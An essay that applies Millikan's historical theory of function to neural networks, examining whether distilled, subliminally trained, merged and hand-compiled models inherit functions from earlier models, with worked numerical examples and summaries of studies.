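Distilled models don't have to receive their teacher's weights. A teacher that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same outputs as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6. A student trained on the outputs of either, with the same layout and both weights starting at 1, will end up with both weights at about 2.45, since 2.45 × 2.45 is about 6. If the teacher's weights were 2 and 4, the student's would both be about 2.83. The student's weights therefore depend on the teacher's only through the outputs. Often the two sets of weights couldn't match anyway, because the student has fewer.

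Hinton and colleagues think it is a mistake to equate a network's knowledge with its weights. They treat knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", which a network of a different shape can also have. On that view, distillation can pass on everything that matters. But on a historical theory of function, a circuit can inherit a function only from a circuit it was copied from.

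A student network is like a child who learns to wave by watching her father. If he had waved with a closed fist, so would she. But her muscles are not copies of his, and she had to learn for herself how to move them. Her wave can still inherit the function of greeting people, because earlier waves greeted people and that is why the gesture spread. By Millikan's definitions, then, the student's answers continue the teacher's lineage, while its circuits start a new one. Unlike the child's muscles, which had functions before she waved, the student's circuits are formed by the training that teaches it the answers. If learning algorithms pass on functions, as in the argument from copied algorithms, those circuits get their functions from gradient descent and not from the teacher.

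Suppose the teacher sends the letter from the bank to the spam folder, and the student learns to do so too. The student has copied its teacher correctly but misclassified the letter. The right standard for judging it depends on why people distil models. Engineers have kept using the method mainly because the small models it produces do their jobs well, so the student's function is more plausibly to catch spam than to match its teacher. If the company picked this teacher because it caught spam, the answers the student inherited also have that function.

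### How closely students match

All this assumes that students end up behaving like their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a student's top answer matched its teacher's. When both were small digit-reading networks of the same design, they agreed over 99% of the time. With larger networks and CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on less than 80% of new photographs, even after training on many extra artificial images. The highest agreement in a comparison of training methods was 86%, for a student trained on the averaged predictions of five networks.

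Even these figures overstate how much the student copies. Two networks that are right 75% and 95% of the time must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled other students from an independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did, so most of the agreement comes from both teachers having learned the same task. A student does learn to classify photographs from its teacher's answers, but it picks up little of what distinguishes that teacher from any other good network.

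Students can even be more accurate than a teacher of the same size, which is possible only because they fail to match it perfectly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the correlation between a student language model's agreement with its teacher and its performance was weak and statistically insignificant. If a student's function were to match its teacher, some of the best students would be defective, which is another reason to think that its function is to do the task.

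Stanton and colleagues attributed the poor match between students and teachers mainly to training. A student of the same design could match its teacher perfectly by having the same weights, but gradient descent does not find them. A smaller network agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. The researchers then started students at various points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. A student that started a quarter of the way along still disagreed with its teacher a lot, but one that started three-eighths of the way along ended with nearly 100% agreement. The students that matched best had therefore inherited their weights partly by copying.

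### The same skull, drawn differently

Two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so the complete picture shows its output for every possible input.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Between generations, a program changed the networks' weights and added neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into the usual layered form without changing its calculations. They then trained another network by gradient descent to produce the same picture. Since the training targets were the first network's outputs, this amounts to distillation.

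Each neuron in these networks has a value at every pixel, so its activity can be viewed as a picture too. In the bred network, the neurons built up the skull in an orderly way. In the trained one, information about a single feature was scattered over several neurons, and neurons that affected one feature also affected others. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation" and suspect that large models have it as well, but their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture.

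The comparison separates the two kinds of descent. A single neuron can make a picture symmetrical by giving the same value at equal distances to the left and right of the centre. Suppose the bred network has such a neuron, and visitors kept choosing pictures that it made symmetrical. The neuron then has the function of making the picture symmetrical, by all three of Millikan's conditions, and unlike a circuit made by gradient descent, it had real rivals. Training copied the picture but not the neuron, so the trained network's skull is just as symmetrical, but perhaps none of its neurons has that function.

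Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically that simple two-layer networks can behave the same with different inner representations, and behave differently with similar ones. They also found that networks have much less freedom in their representations if their behaviour must withstand small random changes to the weights. In the network that multiplies twice, for example, if each weight varies randomly by about 0.1, the output varies by about 0.61 with weights of 1 and 6, but by only 0.35 with two weights of 2.45. Teachers and students that have to be robust in this way will therefore both tend towards two weights of 2.45, whether or not one learned from the other. So a student's circuit can resemble its teacher's without being inherited from it.

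Engineers can also copy circuits deliberately. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes adding a loss term that rewards students for having circuits that work like the teacher's. Students trained this way had internal mechanisms closer to their teachers' and performed better than students trained on the outputs alone. In this case the circuits themselves pass Millikan's test, because a teacher with different circuits would have given the student different ones.

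### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Student models sometimes acquire traits that their training data doesn't seem to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes their best-known experiment. The researchers told a language model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They then trained a student made from the same original model on those lists, and afterwards it too tended to name owls as its favourite animal. The preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has different starting weights.

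The effect is easier to study with handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used a network with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to read digits using only the ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although it saw no digits during training, it read an average of 55.3% of digits correctly over 100 runs, where guessing would get about 10%.

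Cloud and colleagues explain this by the shared start. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by the list of amounts d. Let g be the slopes of a spare output for some input, which say how much the output rises for a small increase in each weight. If the changes are small, the teacher's spare output now differs from the student's by g·d, which means that each change is multiplied by its slope and the results are added up. To reduce the difference, gradient descent moves the student's weights by η(g·d)g, where η is a small positive number set by the learning rate. Multiplying this movement by the teacher's gives

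η(g·d)g · d = η(g·d)²

A square is never negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's weights overall. Suppose the teacher's two weights changed by 3 and 4, and the slopes are 1 and −1. Then g·d is −1, and with η = 0.1 the student's weights change by −0.1 and +0.1. The first weight moves the wrong way, but the distance from the teacher's weights still falls from 5 to 4.98. The teacher's weights moved in a direction that improved its reading of digits, so a step partly in that direction improves the student's reading too.

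*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for the outputs instead of the weights. It also explains why more spare outputs help, since each one can reveal more of the directions in which the teacher's weights moved. Random noise works well as an input because it activates the network broadly, while more regular images may not activate the parts needed to read digits.

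The argument strictly covers only small changes. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the argument guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of the rest of its training, and that a teacher that has moved far from its initial weights may pass on a smaller share of what it learned. This may be why starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference in Stanton and colleagues' experiments. Those students agreed with their teacher on 77.1% of test photographs, and students that began from other random weights agreed on 77.2%.

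Kitkana and Arora therefore checked the direction of the student's steps throughout training. On 78% of steps, it pointed slightly towards better digit reading, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed the helpful part from every step, the student learned the spare outputs as well as before but read only 10.1% of digits correctly. In this network, then, the student learns to read digits through the small but persistent helpful part of its steps.

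In Millikan's terms, the pull toward the teacher also passes on some of its weights. The student's weights end up nearer the teacher's because of where the teacher's went, and would have moved elsewhere if the teacher's had. The two models were already similar because they started from the same weights, like siblings with a common parent.

### What passes in language models

Something similar may happen inside language models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's number lists gave the student a similar vector. Adding that vector to the original model made it favour the animal, and undoing the student's change along the vector removed more than half of the effect. If they are right,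 the student copies part of the mechanism behind the teacher's preference as well as the preference itself.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree only in part with Blank and colleagues. When they steered the teacher with a vector, the student learned the vector, matching it most closely at the layer where they had added it. When they gave the teacher an instruction instead, the student gained the same animal preference but not the vector. The two studies may have looked for different things, because Hadley and Gultepe got their vector by asking models about the animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the change that the instruction made. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on data from instructed teachers, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account.

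A shared start is also not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models called Pythia. They trained teachers to favour certain animals, then trained students on numbers the teachers produced. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

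| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

All four results were statistically significant, so a preference can pass between models with different starting weights, but usually only weakly. Tang and colleagues also distilled with the teacher's full probabilities, and students from the same model as the teacher then had no consistent advantage. But a teacher that favours bears also gives the word "bear" a higher probability in ordinary text, so those probabilities are related to the trait. When the researchers kept only the ten most likely words at each point and left out animal names, transfer fell sharply, and almost nothing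 passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

The effect is also unreliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that only some open models show it, and that small changes in wording could change the results a lot. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often gain a trait related to the teacher's, sometimes along with the teacher's own trait. When a student gains only the related trait, the teacher has influenced it without being copied.

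### Whether the function passes too

A trait can pass from teacher to student without having any function. The teacher model preferred owls because it was instructed to, and nobody kept or copied it for that preference. The preference is like a stain that a photocopier reproduces along with the text. The researchers did want to see whether it would spread, but that gives it a purpose in their experiment, not a function that the student inherits.

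A student can inherit part of a skill from training on unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, and it reached 95.2% accuracy. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after filtering out anything about counting letters or spelling. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In an earlier version of the experiment, accuracy rose to only 44.1%, but a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%, so the gain came from the teacher's training.

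The student can also learn an entirely new function. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task its earlier training could not have prepared it for. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best simple linear formula. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose explained none of it, though it did learn to answer with four numbers.

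The student inherited more than a single steering vector. The best vector that Dubiński and colleagues found did as well as the student on the random network's ordinary inputs, but on inputs outside the training range it explained only 11% of the variation, compared with the student's 29%. For counting letters, the best vector reached 48.8%. Blank and colleagues' explanation of animal preferences therefore doesn't seem to cover these skills.

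Suppose a company distils a chat model because users like its conversational style, and the student also acquires some skill at counting letters, which nobody notices. Judging by the student's own training, this skill doesn't seem to have the function of counting letters. Gradient descent changed the student's weights because the changes made its chat answers more like the teacher's, and better counting was a side effect.

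But the teacher had the skill because it had produced correct counts, and the student has the skill because the teacher did. That makes the student's skill more like the backup of a working spam filter, which exists indirectly because the filter worked. If training counts as selection, the student inherits the function along with the skill. Someone who agrees with Roloff that being left in place by training isn't proper selection could say that the student inherited the skill but not the function. If the student did inherit the function, its wrong counts are mistakes. Otherwise they are just unhelpful, unless someone has since given the student the job of counting.

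Even if the skill inherits the function, the student's circuits may not. A circuit would inherit it only if it were a copy of one in the teacher, and the letter-counting experiment measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether any circuits were copied.

### Weights from Llama, reasoning from R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models distilled from it. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), four of the six started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and two from Meta's Llama, with 8 and 70 billion. According to the same report, DeepSeek trained each model for two or three passes through 800,000 examples. These came mostly from R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which describes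 the method as transferring R1's outputs into the smaller models.

The distilled Llama models therefore have two kinds of ancestor. They were fine-tuned from Llama's weights, so a Llama circuit that survived the further training keeps whatever function it had. They learned their way of reasoning from text that R1 generated, so they would have turned out differently if R1 had reasoned differently, even though none of their weights came from R1.

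DeepSeek trained R1 partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training strengthens whatever the model did when it reached a correct answer. R1-Zero, a version trained this way from the start, came to check its own work and go back over earlier steps. If this training counts as selection, checking has the function of catching errors, since it persisted because it led to correct answers. A Llama model distilled from R1 inherits both the checking and its function, although DeepSeek did not train that model by reinforcement learning.

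A distilled model might inherit only the appearance of checking its answers. DeepSeek trained the distilled models to write what R1 wrote, so a model could learn to write "let me check that" in the right places and then repeat its first answer, whether or not it was right. On Cummins's account, the phrase would not have the function of catching errors, because it catches none, while on Millikan's it would have that function and fail to perform it. DeepSeek reports that the distilled models did better than small models it had trained directly by reinforcement learning. The comparison is the company's own and covers the models' results, not how they reached them, but it suggests that they learned more than the phrases.

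R1 and the distilled models do not share starting weights, so the effect that Cloud and colleagues describe should be weak here. The distilled models could still have picked up unintended habits from R1's text, such as a preference for certain words, but most of what they learned from R1 was probably visible in that text.

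## Merged models

DeepSeek's distilled Llama models took their weights from one model and their way of reasoning from another, whereas a merged model combines the weights of several models. Merging takes little compute because it requires only arithmetic on weight files and no training. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reports that merges made by enthusiasts had come to dominate the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models.

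### Averaging, adding and stacking

The simplest merge is an average. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the lists of weights of two networks with the same layout, the merged weights are

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the first parent's share. The rule applies to each weight separately. With λ = 0.5, weights of 0.4 and 0.8 in the same position give 0.6.

Engineers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out examples and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averages the versions' weights instead. The average of 72 fine-tuned versions of an image model classified 79.97% of the photographs in a standard test correctly, against 80.38% for the best single version. A "greedy soup", which starts with the best version, tries adding the others in order of accuracy and keeps each one only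 if the average does no worse on the held-out examples, reached 81.03%. On five collections of less familiar images, such as sketches, the best single version scored 47.83%, the full average 51.45% and the greedy soup 50.75%. With a much larger model, the greedy soup scored 90.94% on the standard test, against 90.78% for the best single version.

A second method adds up the changes that fine-tuning made. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θₖ the weights of a copy fine-tuned on task k. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference between them a task vector:

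τₖ = θₖ − θ₀

In the general form that *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) analyses, each difference has its own multiplier:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Suppose a weight was 0.5 in the original, and fine-tuning moved it to 0.4 in one copy and 0.8 in another. The differences are −0.1 and +0.3. Adding both to the original weight gives 0.7. Averaging the two copies gives 0.6, which is the same as adding half of each difference, so averaging dilutes what each copy learned in a way that adding does not.

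Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an image model on eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs and recognising cars. They subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's weights, then added the differences for several tasks to the original model. Models made with two differences kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy on average, and the best model made with all eight kept 91.2%. One reason this works is that the differences for unrelated tasks were nearly at right angles to each other. If one task changes two weights by 3 and 4 and another changes them by 4 and −3, the second change moves the network neither forwards nor backwards along the direction of the first. The angles were furthest from 90 degrees for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit reading.

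The third method stacks layers from different models. A network's layers run in sequence, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. If A₁ to A₃₂ are the layers of one model and B₁ to B₃₂ those of another, a stack might compute

output = B₃₂(… B₁₅(A₂₀(… A₁(input))))

Each layer keeps its old weights, but some are now next to different layers. The merged model can also have more layers than either parent. The one in this example has 38 instead of 32. Enthusiasts call the method Frankenmerging.

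Stacking can join models with different layouts, but averaging and adding need matching lists of weights. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) describes two ways to meet this requirement when models differ in size. One enlarges the smaller model to the larger one's dimensions before averaging, and the other cuts the larger model down. The weights removed by cutting have no effect on the merged model, so by Millikan's test it reproduces nothing from them, even though the model they came from is one of its parents.

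### Descent from several parents

Millikan's definitions allow a thing to have several ancestors. In her rough definition of 1989, she writes of reproducing "some prior item or items". Matthen quotes a later passage in which members of a historical kind come "from one another or from the same models". In biology, Godfrey-Smith starts from the similar idea that a new individual comes about mainly through the causal role of one or more specific earlier individuals of broadly the same kind. So a thing with several parents can still have a functional history, though these passages don't discuss averages.

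Averaging a weight of 0.4 from one parent and 0.8 from the other gives a merged weight of 0.6. The merged weight depends on both parents, so if the first parent's weight had been 0.5, the merged weight would have been 0.65. But it is not a copy of either parent's weight, because a copy is supposed to be like its original and neither parent had 0.6. Averaging can preserve some features that the parents share. If both parents' weights are positive, so is their average. If one weight is larger than the weight next to it in both parents, it is also larger in the merged model.

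People pass on words in much the same way. A child who hears a word from several speakers may pronounce its vowel slightly differently from all of them. The child's word still belongs to the same family because it has the features that let listeners recognise it. Millikan (2002) says in *Biofunctions* that even a mispronounced word that nobody understands may have the functions of the lineage from which the speaker copied it.

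Averaging loses many other shared features, including some that matter. For example, two networks might each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. If the first has the weights 1 and 6 and the second has 6 and 1, both multiply by 6. Their average has two weights of 3.5, so it multiplies by 12.25. Merging has changed the product of the weights, which is the feature that made the parents useful.

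Other merging rules make the merged model depend unevenly on its parents. TIES-Merging, which Akiba and colleagues used, first discards the smallest changes in each task vector. It then adds up the remaining changes to each weight and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If three parents changed a weight by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, the total is positive and the merge uses +0.2, the average of the first two. If the third change were −0.3, the result would be the same. If it were −0.5, the total would be negative and the merge would use −0.5. In the first two cases, the third parent's change is left out of the average, though a large enough negative change would have excluded the other two instead.

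A merge can even give a model the opposite of a parent's trait. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of its outputs that were toxic from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original weights instead of adding them. The new model produced toxic text 0.8% of the time, with almost no loss of fluency. Members of Millikan's first-order families have the same or similar character, so by her definition the new model doesn't inherit the fine-tuned model's toxicity, although subtracting the changes that caused it made the new model less toxic than the original.

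### Blending and recombination

Before biologists accepted Gregor Mendel's results, many of them thought that offspring blend their parents' traits the way paints mix. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out a problem this posed for Darwin. If a single animal has a useful new trait, its offspring get half of it, their offspring a quarter, and so on until almost none of it is left for selection to favour. Genes avoid this problem because parents pass them on whole. In 1966 the biologist George Williams defined a gene as "that which separates and recombines with appreciable frequency", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*.

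Averaging models blends their weights. If one of eight fine-tuned parents has developed a circuit that the others lack, an equal average keeps an eighth of each weight change that produced it. The parents' weights can't be recovered from the merged model alone, because a merged weight of 0.6 could have come from 0.4 and 0.8 or from 0.5 and 0.7.

Stacked layers do fit Williams's definition, since a later merge can take a layer out of the stack unaltered. A circuit that lies within one layer is copied whole, so by Millikan's definitions it keeps whatever functions it had. But a stacked layer may get input unlike any it got in its original model, whereas a gene usually ends up among the same kind of neighbours after recombination, because chromosomes normally exchange stretches at matching places. Akiba and colleagues report that even swapping two adjacent layers of one language model makes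 it worse. When they stacked layers from different models, they multiplied the signals between layers by correction factors, and leaving these out cut performance by more than 20 percent.

Millikan allows that a thing may fail "through no abnormality of [its] own" because the background conditions that helped its ancestors are missing. A stack could therefore produce only gibberish even though each of its layers is a perfect copy that still has its functions.

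### An average that always gives zero

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail completely even when both networks compute the same function. Suppose a small network compares the rainfall at two gauges, one on a hill (x₁) and one in a valley (x₂). It uses relu, a common step that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Network A computes relu(x₁) − relu(x₂) with two hidden units, which are the intermediate values between the input and the output. The first unit depends on the hill gauge and the second on the valley gauge. Network B computes the same function with the two units swapped.

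| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | relu(x₁) | relu(x₂) | 1 × unit 1 − 1 × unit 2 |
| B | relu(x₂) | relu(x₁) | −1 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2 |
| Average of A and B | relu(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) | relu(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) | 0 × unit 1 + 0 × unit 2 |

If 30 millimetres of rain fall on the hill and 10 in the valley, A and B both give 20. In the averaged model, both units have the value 20, but the output multiplies each of them by 0, so the model gives 0 for every input. An output of 0 would normally mean equal rainfall at both gauges. A mixture of three-quarters A and one-quarter B gives 5, a quarter of the right answer.

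Whether the averaged network is malfunctioning or has no function depends on how it could have acquired one. It didn't acquire one by direct copying. Each of its six weights depends on both parents, but A and B worked because each unit responded to one gauge and the output subtracted one unit from the other. The average has neither feature, so it lacks the character that a first-order family of rainfall networks would share.

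The averaged network may still have a derived function. People keep using merging programs because the merged networks often do what their parents did, so a merging program plausibly has the relational function of producing a network that does the parents' job. Millikan says that producers sometimes work under conditions that are not normal for them, and that their products may then lack the normal structure and be unable to perform their functions. Merging parents whose units are in different orders would be such a condition. On this reading, the averaged network has the function of comparing rainfall but fails at it, except when the two gauges happen to agree. This applies Millikan's definitions to merging, which she does not discuss.

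Merging programs spread because people wanted models that worked. I think this answers the objection that the program worked perfectly because its job was to average numbers and it averaged all six correctly. The derived reading therefore seems to me to fit the case better, and it also explains why the owner would say that the merge had gone wrong.

The case is harder if someone averages a rainfall network with a spam filter that happens to have the same layout. The parents share no job that the merged network could take over. People merge models with different skills in the hope of getting both, so one could say that this network has both functions but performs neither. One could also say that merging has never succeeded with such parents, so its past successes give this network no function. Millikan's definitions don't seem to settle which view is right.

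### Why a shared start helps

Networks like A and B are common because separately trained networks usually have similar units in different places. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings of its units. Averaging two networks with different orderings mixes units that have unrelated functions. In Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, plain averages of separately trained networks performed much worse than the original networks.

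Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly avoid this. The seventh unit in each copy descends from the seventh unit of the original, and gentle fine-tuning leaves it doing roughly the same job. The copies' weights also stay close together, so averaging them changes the result little. For example, if one network multiplies its input by 2 and then 3, and another by 2.4 and then 2.5, both multiply it by 6. Averaging their weights gives a network that multiplies by 2.2 × 2.75 = 6.05.

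Researchers often picture the possible settings of a network's weights as a landscape, where height is the error. Good networks lie in valleys, or basins. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that networks trained from the same pre-trained weights stay in one basin, where averaging them does no harm. Wortsman and colleagues found that the most accurate network often had weights between those of two fine-tuned versions. Averaging helped more when the two had moved away from their starting weights in more different directions.

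The common ancestor can be a partly trained model. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) reports a finding by Frankle and colleagues that networks end up in the same connected region even if they share only the first stretch of their training. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that copies of one pre-trained model, fine-tuned on language tasks, can still settle in a few different basins. Models in the same basin tended to handle unfamiliar examples similarly. Reordering the units did not bring the basins together, since the units were already aligned.

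When the order of the units is the problem, engineers can fix it before averaging. Swapping B's two units, together with their weights, turns B into A without changing its outputs, so the average of the two is then A. Ainsworth and colleagues describe several ways of finding the right order in larger networks. One compares how the units respond to the same inputs. Another uses only the weights and chooses the order that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the two networks' weights. For A and B, this sum is 12 before the swap and 0 after it. Finding the best order for a deep network is generally infeasible, so this method reorders one layer at a time and repeats until nothing improves, which takes seconds to minutes.

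Ainsworth and colleagues moved in small steps from one network's weights to the other's and recorded how far the loss, a measure of error, rose above the average of the two networks' losses. Alignment eliminated this rise for wide versions of ResNet, an image network, trained separately on small photographs. On the larger ImageNet collection, alignment reduced the rise by 67%. Narrow networks remained hard to join. The researchers also trained two networks on different parts of a collection with 100 categories. One saw 20% of the examples from the first 50 categories and 80% of those from the rest, and the other saw the reverse. On the whole collection, the merged network had a lower loss than either original network, but not a higher accuracy.

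An earlier procedure for merging many networks aligned each one with the average of all the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a bad network, like the average of A and B. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, so that eight networks become one in three rounds. Each of the eight then contributes an eighth, as great-grandparents do on average.

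When two separately trained networks are merged after alignment, the matched units have no common ancestor, unlike the units averaged in a merge of two copies of one model. They came to do the same job independently, like the wings of birds and bats. The merged unit descends from both, and both did the job, so each line of descent satisfies Millikan's condition about ancestors. Nothing like this happens in animals, because a bird and a bat can't have offspring together.

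### Merges chosen by their scores

A person can merge models and publish the result without running it. The merged model may have functions from its parents, the merging program or its maker's intentions, but nothing has yet selected the merged model itself. Selection can start when people compare it with others.

Akiba and colleagues merged models systematically. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, and started from three models that other people had fine-tuned from the same original, Mistral-7B. One was good at Japanese and the other two at mathematics in English. They counted an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

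| Model | How it came about | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | parent | 9.6% |
| WizardMath (English mathematics) | parent | 18.4% |
| Abel (English mathematics) | parent | 30.0% |
| All three, TIES-Merging | standard settings | 4.4% |
| All three, TIES-Merging with DARE | standard settings | 35.2% |
| Abel and Shisa Gamma, stacked | standard settings | 0.0% |
| All three, TIES-Merging with DARE | best of 1,000 trials | 52.0% |
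| Abel and Shisa Gamma, stacked | search over many stacks | 36.4% |
| The 52.0% merge and Shisa Gamma, stacked | search over many stacks | 55.2% |

DARE deletes a random share of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. The search for the 52.0% merge adjusted only six numbers, two for each parent, which set how many of that parent's changes to keep and how heavily to weight them. An evolutionary algorithm tried a few combinations at a time, scored each merged model on 1,069 problems, and drew the next combinations from around the best ones. The scores in the table come from 250 other problems.

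The program made each candidate model afresh from the same three parents, so no candidate was a copy of another. The recipe, the list of six numbers, passed from round to round. The recipes are like genes and the merged models like bodies, and the recipes that spread did so because their models solved more problems. The candidates also competed with one another, unlike the successive versions of a network in ordinary training. The file the researchers kept existed because of what the best candidate had done, so copies of it meet all three of Millikan's conditions for the direct function of solving mathematics problems in Japanese.

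The parents could hardly have passed on the function of solving arithmetic problems in Japanese, since they mostly failed at that task. They could pass on Japanese and arithmetic, which they did well separately. The merge that scored 35.2% beat all three parents even though nobody had selected it over rivals, so a merge can gain a new ability without selection. If that model has the function of solving these problems, the function comes from its makers' purpose rather than its own history.

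Selection for one skill can also improve others. The search scored only mathematics, but the 52.0% merge also averaged 70.5 on nine general Japanese tasks, against 66.1 for its Japanese parent. That gain is a side effect of the search, although the merge may have inherited Japanese-language functions from its parent.

Choosing the model with the highest score doesn't always select for an ability. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned language models on four tasks, then found 427 public models whose task vectors might improve them. For each task, they used held-out data to choose the best candidate and its multiplier. Average accuracy rose from 78.1% to 78.6%. With so many candidates, luck can decide which one scores highest. If 427 equally good models each answered 1,000 questions with an 80% chance of being right each time, the luckiest would probably score about 84%. Someone who kept that model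 would have selected it without selecting *for* anything, because no feature of the model caused its higher score.

Greedy soups have a milder version of this problem. A model stays in the soup even if it leaves the held-out score unchanged, so some of the models included may not have helped. The problem is smaller for a model that raised the score, because Wortsman and colleagues compared the soup with and without it and kept it for the difference it made. But this comparison, like a user's choice between weight files, doesn't single out any one circuit.

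Merging can also be repeated over many rounds. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ColD Fusion, in which several participants fine-tune a shared base model on their own tasks, average the results into an improved base model, and repeat. Later models descend from earlier averages as well as from the first model. If an averaged circuit helps in one round and training keeps it in the next because it helped, it can acquire a function, even though none of the circuits that were averaged had the same weights.

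## Weights written by hand or by a compiler

Fine-tuned, distilled and merged networks all get something from earlier networks. A person can also work out a network's weights on paper and type them in, without training anything or starting from another network's weights. Such a network has no parents, so any function it has must come from somewhere else.

### A network for a stair light

Many staircases have one light and two switches, one at the bottom and one at the top. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, so flipping either switch always changes it. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or", or XOR. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, a network for the lamp is

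output = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Relu turns negative numbers into 0, as in the rainfall network. The first unit counts the switches that are up. The second is 0 unless both switches are up.

| x₁ | x₂ | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A network without hidden units can't follow this rule. Its output would be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Its outputs for "both down" and "both up" add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do its outputs for the two cases with one switch up. But under the rule, the first total should be 0 and the second 2.

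The engineer who wrote the network can explain every number in it. The −2, for example, cancels the first unit's 2 when both switches are up. If the engineer types −1 by mistake, the output for two raised switches is 2 − 1 = 1, and the lamp stays on. The network then correctly follows a different rule, "at least one switch is up", so it is faulty only if it was supposed to follow the first rule.

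### Compiling a program into weights

Setting weights one at a time soon becomes impractical. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and the layers in between work on each token separately.

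One of the example programs calculates, for each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens up to and including that position are the letter "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks every "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr draws a graph of these operations and works out which values each variable can take. It turns each operation into a block of weights, using a library of blocks that the researchers engineered by hand. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers, reserves a separate place in the lists for each variable, and writes out the weights.

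The compiled network keeps 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. The computation needs only two layers, but the network has four because the layout always pairs an attention layer with a feed-forward layer, in that order. The first and last layers do nothing.

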